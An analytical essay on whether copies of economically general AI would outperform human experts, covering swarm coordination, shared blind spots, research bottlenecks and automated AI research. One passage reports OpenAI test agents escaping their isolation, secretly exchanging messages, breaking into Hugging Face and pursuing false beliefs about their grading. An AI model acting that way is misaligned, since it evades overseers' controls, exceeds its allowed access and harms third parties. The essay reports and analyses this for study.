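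Differences between the tasks may partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the failure of the teams of 100. One agent can work on pandoc's handling of tables while another works on footnotes, and the finished program needs both. When two agents try to speed up the same short piece of code, only the faster version matters. Zhan and colleagues also used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better tools for tracking which agent was doing what. Nobody has yet varied the task, model and tools one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

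Whether a manager helps also depends on the work. The central agent helped with financial analysis, where it was clear how to divide the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks shown. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's discoveries only through it.

Smaller teams may be cheaper to run, even where large teams produce better work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had up to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. The number of possible pairs of agents grows from 28 in a team of eight to 496 in a team of 32. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications, so teams of eight may not build the best ones.

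### Many problems or one

When copies work on unrelated problems, their output simply adds up. Looking for security flaws in software is close to this. Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm of agents with a set of independent ones. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the core code, where the independent agents were told to look, the two methods were about equally efficient. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so someone who wanted to find as many as possible would use both.

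A single problem is harder to divide among copies. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. Suppose a proof has 100 steps that each take a day, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20. One copy would need 100 days, and any number of copies working at the same speed would need at least 20. If all 100 steps formed a single chain, extra copies would save no time.

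Toby Ord has measured how quickly the returns to more agents diminish. He found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Each agent used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, the swarm could finish in about half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Imas and colleagues express this as an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, since 10^0.48 is about 3 and 10^0.68 is about 5.

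In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues from data like these that adding agents mainly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

But speed matters when the comparison has a deadline. If a problem would take people 30 years and a swarm five, the swarm outperforms them on any deadline between five and 30 years, even if it never has an idea that people couldn't have had. Naam's argument is stronger for problems that the model can't solve however long it works.

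The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't settle the dispute. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. But the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He thinks the ability of single agents to work on a problem for a long time matters far more. If he is right, today's swarms are mostly collections of strong agents working separately.

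### Could AIs coordinate better than people?

Large human organisations waste effort for reasons that may not apply to AI. Imas and colleagues discuss three: people have limited attention and memory, find it hard to put much of what they know into words, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one model could pass on their complete working notes, interpret them in the same way, and all pursue the same goal.

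However, copies can share everything much more easily than they can read it. At 35 tokens per second each, 1,000 copies write 35,000 tokens per second. If each copy can hold 128,000 tokens in its context, that output would fill it in less than four seconds. A copy that had to follow it all would have no time for its own work. Large groups of copies therefore need summaries, specialists and some way to decide who has to know what, as companies do. A longer context or a better search tool would help, but the amount to read grows with every new copy.

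Sharing also makes copies more alike. If every copy reads the same notes, all of them can absorb the same mistake, and r goes up. To counter this, the people who run the copies can keep some teams completely isolated, start others from different assumptions, and compare the results at the end. Managers of human teams can rarely do this so thoroughly. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this approach with parallel teams.

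A shared goal also doesn't guarantee useful work. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on shared false beliefs about how the test would grade them instead of doing their tasks. Clark cites the attack as an example of agents achieving more together than they would separately. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents cooperated impressively but on something nobody had asked them to do.

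Coordination may improve quickly, because developers have only recently begun to train for it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that most early multi-agent systems required little coordination. Some had every agent attempt the same task, and others gave each agent a part that couldn't interfere with the rest. Now that agents often edit the same software, they have to avoid undoing each other's work. Training them to do so can be inexpensive. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) includes a training example for swarms of small agents that costs about $50. But OpenAI researchers report that agents they train together easily fall into working separately.

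Part of the answer follows from the definition of economically general AI. Managing a group is paid work, so copies of such an AI should be able to run an organisation at least roughly as well as people do. Current agents are not economically general, so their failures are weak evidence about an AI that could do a good manager's job.

The definition doesn't specify r, though. The copies could all be excellent professionals and still have the same blind spots. A hospital would have this problem if its 50 excellent doctors had all learned from the same faulty textbook, and no manager could solve it by reorganizing them.

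### Adjusting the number of copies

Imperfect coordination changes how many copies it takes to beat the human benchmark. Suppose n workers on one problem achieve as much as n^c workers whose efforts add up perfectly, where c measures how well they coordinate. If c is 0.75 for people, as in the example with coders and writers, then 30,000 experts achieve as much as about 2,280 perfectly combined workers. The table shows how many copies would match the 30,000 experts if each copy has the skill and speed of one expert and works the same hours.

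| Coordination of the copies | Copies needed to match the experts in ten years | Copies needed to do it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, the same as the experts | 30,000 | 650,000 |
| 0.68, the top of Ord's range | 87,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.48, the bottom of Ord's range | 9.9 million | 1.2 billion |

If copies coordinate as well as people do, imperfect teamwork makes no difference to the ten-year test, because it affects the human experts just as much. For the stricter test of finishing in one year, imperfect teamwork roughly doubles the number of copies needed. At the bottom of Ord's range, the copies would then have no realistic chance of passing the one-year test, because today's chips could run only around 50 million copies of a current model.

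Running each copy faster avoids the penalty because it adds no more copies to coordinate. At a coordination of 0.68, 87,000 copies working ten times as fast as people could do as much in a year as 2.6 million copies working at human speed.

These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured the coordination of 30,000 scientists on this scale, and Ord's range comes from much smaller groups of current agents, so it could easily be wrong for an AI that can do every manager's job.

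Adding copies doesn't make up for a blind spot they all share. Suppose a question depends on judgement, with no quick way to check the answer, and that the correlation between errors, r, is 0.2 for copies of one AI but only 0.01 for experts who trained in different countries and traditions. Then 300,000 copies count as 5 independent judges, and 30,000 experts count as nearly 100. People share textbooks and fashions too, so their r might be higher. But if the copies' errors are much more alike than people's, humanity could keep an advantage on such questions even if each copy is as good as any individual expert.

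The most promising way to reduce this advantage is to use several models with different training, since Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit by mixing models. A company with only one economically general AI would have to develop others that really think differently, or buy access to its competitors' models. Until then, a forecaster can be fairly confident that copies will combine well on a project like designing an airliner, which has thousands of parts that engineers can test. The forecaster has much less reason to be confident about a question like which of several theories of ageing deserves the next decade of research.

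## Find what more thinking cannot speed up

The fifth premise of the inference, that nothing other than thinking limits the result, is false for most of science if taken literally. But people have to wait for drug trials too, so a bottleneck can slow AI down without letting people outperform it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the formula that now has his name:

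speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P ÷ N)

Here N is the number of processors and P is the share of the work that can run in parallel. The formula also works for research if P is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking and N is how many times faster AI thinks. The remaining share, 1 − P, is time spent waiting for things that faster thinking does not shorten, such as cell growth, trials or the building of equipment.

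If 10% of a ten-year project is waiting, infinitely fast thinking cuts the project to one year, making it ten times as fast. If 30% is waiting, the project still takes three years, making it about 3.3 times as fast.

| Share of time that is fixed | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
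| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The bar that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI is to finish in about a tenth of the time the human experts take. An AI therefore can't meet it on any project where more than a tenth of that time is fixed. If exactly a tenth is fixed, the AI would have to think infinitely fast. If 5% is fixed, thinking 19 times as fast as the experts is enough.

Better thinking often reduces the waiting, contrary to the assumption so far. Suppose one of 100 compounds works, each test takes a month, and the laboratory can run only one test at a time. Testing the compounds in random order takes about 50 months on average. A chemist who can narrow the list to five compounds that include the working one needs three months on average, even though each test still takes a month.

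*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that if tests were cheap and fast, researchers could try everything, and intelligence would be worth relatively little. Slow tests limit AI's speed, but they also make it more valuable to choose the right test, which AI might do better than people.

Copies can also work on other problems while they wait. Under Gustafson's law, which Liang mentions and which is a counterpoint to Amdahl's, extra processors can do more work in the same time even when they can't finish a fixed job much sooner. A company studying 50 diseases would benefit, but someone with one of those diseases would still have to wait for the trial.

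### A drug trial

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to biomedicine. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of biological processes that nobody can hurry.

If AI does the mental work 100 times as fast, the project still takes about 12 months, only a threefold speedup. If robots also do the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three months needed for biological processes then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

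The factors of 100 and 25 come from the best results on particular tasks. For example, one automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days, when a person would need about half a day for each. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether such factors were plausible for whole projects. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the estimate was too high, as did seven of the eight for running experiments. The sample was very small, and the researchers answered before the AI breakthroughs of 2026. Their projects had taken six years on average, including about 20 months of physical work. Without laboratory robots, those projects would have been only 3.6 times as fast even if the thinking had taken no time.

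Developing a drug involves much more waiting than that. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* puts synthesis at days to weeks, toxicity tests at weeks to months, clinical trials at years and long-term observation at decades. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a company that used AI to find a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, which is more than three times as fast. But if the later tests still take six years, the whole project shrinks from about 11.5 years to 7.5, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

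The COVID-19 vaccines show that faster thinking can save very little time, even when much of the waiting is avoidable. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most those two days. Eleven months was still extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, because companies overlapped stages that they normally do one after another and built up production before they had results. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers and had to run until a set number of them were infected, so a larger trial would have finished sooner. But it would still have had to wait four weeks between doses and then collect the two months of safety data that regulators wanted after the second dose.

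An AI that was better at planning could therefore remove a lot of waiting that looks unavoidable. How much waiting remains depends on the disease. Researchers can show within months that a vaccine for a fast-spreading virus works, but they may need decades to show that a drug prevents dementia in old age.

### A mathematical proof

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require trials on patients. If programs could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, and that day were the only fixed part of a ten-year project, the maximum speedup would be about 3,650 times. This is one reason AI could surpass humanity in mathematics long before it does in medicine.

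But some proofs need a lot of computing power. One example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The mathematician Heinrich Heesch had a promising method in the 1960s but couldn't get enough time on a large computer. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finished a proof in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computing. In the 1990s another team found a proof with 633 cases to check instead of more than 1,400, so better ideas replaced some of the computing.

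Computing power is a bottleneck for AI because AI needs it both to think and to run simulations. If a company uses its chips for a large climate simulation, it can run fewer copies of its AI until the simulation finishes. Genewein and colleagues note that even researchers who exist only as software have to wait for large simulations, though faster computers shorten the wait.

Until recently, checking was a bottleneck in mathematics too. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Twelve referees spent years checking it and were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent about a decade writing a version that a computer could check, and finished in 2014. An AI that writes its proofs in Lean from the start avoids both delays.

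### Checking when there is no proof checker

Most fields have nothing like Lean. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the main limit on economic growth will be people's capacity to check AI's work. According to the paper, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The paper's greatest concern is tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

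They think this also explains which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, but judging a plan for reorganising a hospital takes far longer.

Suppose a hospital's specialists write 10 treatment plans a week and have time to check 20. If AI writes 1,000 plans a week, the specialists can still check only 20, so a hundredfold increase in plans doubles the number the hospital can trust.

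Economically general AI could also check the plans, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if the checker shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work. They also expect human checkers to become scarcer, because junior staff will no longer do the routine work that used to turn them into experts.

Their argument is strong about how much AI output society can safely use, but much weaker as a reason to think people would beat the AI on a single problem. On a single problem, the AI has to produce only one answer that passes checking, and an answer from 30,000 human experts would need checking too. People would have an advantage only if they could check their own work more easily than the AI's, as they might if the AI's reasoning were enormously long.

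### Access and permission

Researchers often wait for other people's decisions. Ethics committees take between 50 and 138 days on average to approve a study, according to figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. Almost all of this time is waiting, and institutions could remove most of it if they wanted to. Several of the eight researchers thought large speedups were plausible here, even though they were sceptical about speeding up experiments.

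Other restrictions exist for good reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because companies couldn't let unsafe cars drive millions of miles in traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy. In a later guide on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

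The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disagrees about self-driving cars. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that they probably needed decades because their software learned so much less from each mile than a teenager does.

That reply works well for driving, where a better learner needs fewer miles, but less well for a drug trial. Patients differ, and some recover without treatment, so even an ideal statistician needs a fair number of patients to tell a modest benefit from luck.

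### The weakest link

Economists have a more flexible version of Amdahl's law, in which one kind of work can partly replace another. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use a "weak link" model, where tasks complement one another and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. With just two equally important tasks, thinking and experiments, the model is

output = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

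The number ρ, which is always below 1, describes how well one task can replace the other. If it is negative, they replace each other poorly, which is the case that Aghion and colleagues study. Suppose thinking, experiments and output all start at 1, and only the amount of thinking grows. Output then becomes:

| How well thinking replaces experiments | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
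|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all (ρ = −4) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The row for ρ = −1 is the same as Amdahl's law for a project with half its time fixed. People who disagree about AI and science may be disagreeing about which row applies. Someone who expects accurate simulations to replace most animal tests is assuming the bottom row, while someone who thinks biology is too complicated for that is assuming one of the others.

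The model builds on an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry such as farming becomes very productive, its products get cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Further growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but the few they still do are so essential that people earn about two-thirds of all income.

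In that simulation, there are always some tasks that only people can do. Restrepo's model gives a very different result because its AGI can do every task. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of that work or a limitless rise in its value. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, as may be true of hospitality or literature. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work as computing power grows, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows as fast as computing power.

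It grows faster still if AI also does science. The growth rates in the long run are

growth of technology = growth of computing ÷ β

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 30%. That would be spectacular by historical standards, but it is steady growth and not a sudden explosion.

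Restrepo's bottlenecks, unlike fixed waiting times, are kinds of work that AI can do, and they stop holding the economy back once enough computing power is available. His model covers physical work by counting energy along with computing power. But in the model, ten times the resources do ten times the work immediately, and nothing has a minimum duration. The model gives good reason to think that economically general AI would end a shortage of laboratory technicians, but no reason to think that it would shorten a five-year trial.

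### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the weak-link model to intelligence. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, and physical tasks, which need a body or a machine in a particular place. Surgery counts as physical even though it takes a lot of thought. If the two kinds of task complement each other and the physical side stays the same, more intelligence helps less and less until it hardly helps at all, which they call intelligence saturation. For example, a better recipe can improve a meal, but somebody still has to cook it, and no recipe makes it a thousand times as enjoyable.

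They expect the physical side to grow slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. They estimate that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. At that rate, it falls by almost the same proportion in 14 months as robot prices did in 30 years.

Their evidence for saturation is suggestive but indirect. Each researcher's contribution to economic growth has been falling by 8–10% a year. Even at their peak, computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. We would expect all of this if physical inputs were limiting what intelligence could achieve. But ideas may also be getting harder to find for reasons unrelated to equipment, and the Danish workers had early chatbots that few people yet knew how to use well.

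Even if intelligence saturates, people may be a long way from the limit, which would leave AI room to outperform them. In the table's row for ρ = −1, people start with an output of 1, and unlimited thinking doubles it. If people already had 20 units of thinking instead of one, their output would be 1.9, and the best possible AI could improve on it by only 5%. Saturation is therefore a serious objection only in fields where people have nearly reached the limit.

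### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many fields people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining error comes from chance. They accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, where speed of calculation matters enormously, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

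Forecasting could have such a limit. Forecasting tournaments often score a prediction by the square of its distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 50% will average 0.25, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. The best possible forecast, 70%, will average 0.21, so a perfect forecaster would be only slightly ahead of a good one.

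The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. Its example is forecasting, which has improved since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get. Researchers have since identified superforecasters, and forecasting websites have found better ways to combine many people's predictions. The group argues similarly that someone who had only ever seen one village would be unlikely to predict how persuasive Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan could be.

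This history shows that the earlier record holders had not reached the limit, but not how much room is left now. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much in forecasting. The limit also depends on what information the forecaster has. An AI that could read every local newspaper might learn enough to raise a forecast from 70% to 90%, and a forecaster who correctly says 90% averages 0.09.

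Persuasion is even harder to judge, because the usual tests require so little of the people being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the AI Futures Project and says Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

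Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, more broadly, that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use AI. Even if this is true, it doesn't affect the inference, which compares AI with people who don't have it. It is a better objection to the claim that AI will make people unnecessary.

### Limits that block superiority and limits that only shrink it

A bottleneck that affects people and AI equally shrinks the AI's lead but doesn't put people ahead. Suppose a drug would take people ten years, with four years of thinking and six years of trials. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need about two weeks for the thinking and the same six years for the trials. Overall, it would be only 1.7 times as fast as people, far below the tenfold bar. But it would still finish almost four years earlier, so it would outperform people on any deadline between about six and ten years.

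People keep up with AI only in special cases, such as problems on which they already do as well as possible. No AI will beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, and election forecasting may be partly like this. The reasonable response is to leave such problems out of the comparison, as Genewein and colleagues do when they require an ASI to be better at "virtually all" tasks.

People could also win if a bottleneck affected only the AI. If regulators required five extra years of safety tests for any drug designed by an AI, the AI would need 11 years and people would need 10. The delay would matter a great deal to patients, but it would result from the rules and wouldn't show that people are better at solving problems. In a fair comparison, both sides would have the same laboratories, volunteers and permissions.

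But the AI needs some way to use the laboratories, so it matters whether economically general AI includes physical work. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' example, adding physical work cuts the project from about 12 months to 3.6. The table shows which limits would disappear.

| Limit | Does AI that does physical work remove it? | Effect on the comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to do laboratory work | Yes, once there are enough robots | None |
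| Time to build equipment | Partly, since factories could run faster | Smaller lead for the AI |
| Growing cells and following patients | No, though better plans may need fewer rounds | Smaller lead for the AI |
| Computing power | Not at first, because new chips take time to make | Smaller lead, or none if thinking uses up the chips |
| Checking results | Partly, since AI can repeat the experiments | Smaller lead, unless people can't check the AI's work at all |
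| Permission | No | People win if the rules are much stricter for AI |
| Chance | No | A tie where people are already at the limit |

The inference therefore requires only a weaker fifth premise, that bottlenecks hold AI back no more than they hold people back. This is much more likely to be true than the strict version. Earlier, a forecaster who was nearly certain of the first two premises and gave each of the other three an 80% chance arrived at about 51%. If the weaker fifth premise has a 95% chance instead, the result rises to about 61%. That is the probability that AI outperforms people by any margin. The probability that it could develop a drug ten times as fast as people is far lower, because AI would have to eliminate most of the waiting time as well as the thinking time.

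## Ask whether automated AI research closes the gap later

Economically general AI might arrive without outperforming humanity, perhaps because each copy costs too much or the copies share too many blind spots. But it can do AI research, so one of its successors might outperform humanity.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic four-step version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

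1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's machine starts out better than any individual at everything, but AI that can do all economically valuable work need not. The bigger problem is that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a machine that can design a slightly better machine won't cause an intelligence explosion if the improvements keep getting smaller.

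The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for human-level systems, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for systems at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
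4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers defends premise 2 by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend, such as a learning program that gets better with more computing power. For premise 3, he imagines a chain of systems. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some margin, and each system can build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least that margin, so a long enough chain reaches AI++.

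The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the margin by which each system beats its maker doesn't shrink. Suppose the first system beats its human makers by 10 points on some scale of intelligence. If every later system adds another 10, the tenth is 100 points ahead of humans. If every system adds half as much as the one before, the chain can go on forever without getting 20 points ahead, even though each system builds a better one.

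Chalmers also adds to each premise the condition that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. By "soon" he means within decades, so even his argument allows for a long delay.

### Three generations of software

There is no agreed scale of intelligence, so it is hard to say whether the margin shrinks. Researchers who model self-improvement mostly measure software efficiency instead. If efficiency doubles, a company can get the same results with half the computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every five months.

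The central quantity in these models is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient. A low r means ideas quickly get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. To double efficiency, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 2.7 if r is 0.7 and 1.7 if r is 1.3. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Therefore

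time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table shows three generations, each twice as efficient as the one before, assuming the first doubling takes five months. The last column gives the time until software is 100 times as efficient. A company that could afford only 3,000 copies of its AI at the start could then run the 300,000 copies that the human benchmark requires.

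| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 months | 6.7 months | 9.1 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.3 | 5 months | 4.3 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 years |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. In the last row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 34 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises along with whatever is growing. They expect something to slow it long before it reaches infinity, giving the curve an S shape, but they don't know when.

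Progress can close the gap even if it slows. At an r of 0.7, the company still gets its 300,000 copies, though almost six years later than at 1.3. This route to outperforming humanity therefore doesn't require an explosion.

But more copies don't guarantee better ideas. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each new capability takes exponentially more computing power than the last, AI will improve slowly even if efficiency grows very fast. A company could then have 300,000 good professionals and still lack the exceptional thinker a problem requires.

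### What researchers think r is

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made one of the most detailed estimates in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is uniformly distributed over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58%. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its physical limits.

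They estimated about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, it will fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it will fit in more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on judgement, because nobody has observed a company without human researchers.

Davidson revised his views after METR published new evidence about Anthropic in November 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, doesn't give a new value for r, but divides the feedback loop into three stages and says how each now looks to him:

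- Better AI does more research work. This effect is much stronger than he had thought.
- More research work adds to total research effort, even without more computing power for experiments. This effect is somewhat stronger than he had thought, but a shortage of computing power could still weaken it later.
- More research effort produces better AI. This effect is a little stronger than he had thought.

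All three changes make accelerating progress more likely, but he thinks it "still could go either way".

### Computing power for experiments

The table above counts only the work of AI researchers. They also have to test their ideas, and most tests of a new training method take computing power. In the example, the number of chips stays the same.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research work and computing power for experiments are equally important:

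research effort = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%. In the three-generation example, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(1/r) ÷ √2 times as long as the one before. If r were 1.3, the doublings would take 5, 6.0 and 7.3 months, so progress would slow. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

That is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute some experiments need. But small experiments may also miss some useful algorithms. Davidson notes that the benefits of some algorithms may only appear in very large training runs, so a company that couldn't keep increasing the size of its runs might never find them.

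Training takes time as well as chips. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting model because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most software improvements. The change made very fast progress less likely in the model. If every training run took three months, the fifth doubling in the accelerating row of the table would be the first to hit that limit, because it would otherwise take about 2.6 months.

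### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find. He relies on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research works like this, each generation of AI will have a harder job than the one before.

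Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer this kind of objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They agree that ideas get harder to find, but r already accounts for this. The outcome depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

The chip example supports their reply. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. Chips still didn't improve explosively, because denser chips did not do chip research. The r for AI software may be much lower than the r for chips.

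Thorstad also objects that we should expect sustained, accelerating growth only if we have strong evidence for it, because most things that grow quickly soon run into some limit. He thinks Chalmers and Bostrom offer too little evidence.

This objection is strong against the claim that AI will become as far superior to us as we are to mice. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will overtake humanity, which may take only a few more doublings. A company that starts with 3,000 copies needs fewer than seven doublings to reach 300,000, and AI software has recently improved by that much in about three years. If growth stopped soon after that, it would be too late for people to keep their lead.

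### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

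METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The result depends quite a lot on the method of analysis.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
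| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A doubling alone wouldn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent doubling comes on top of most of that increase.

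METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

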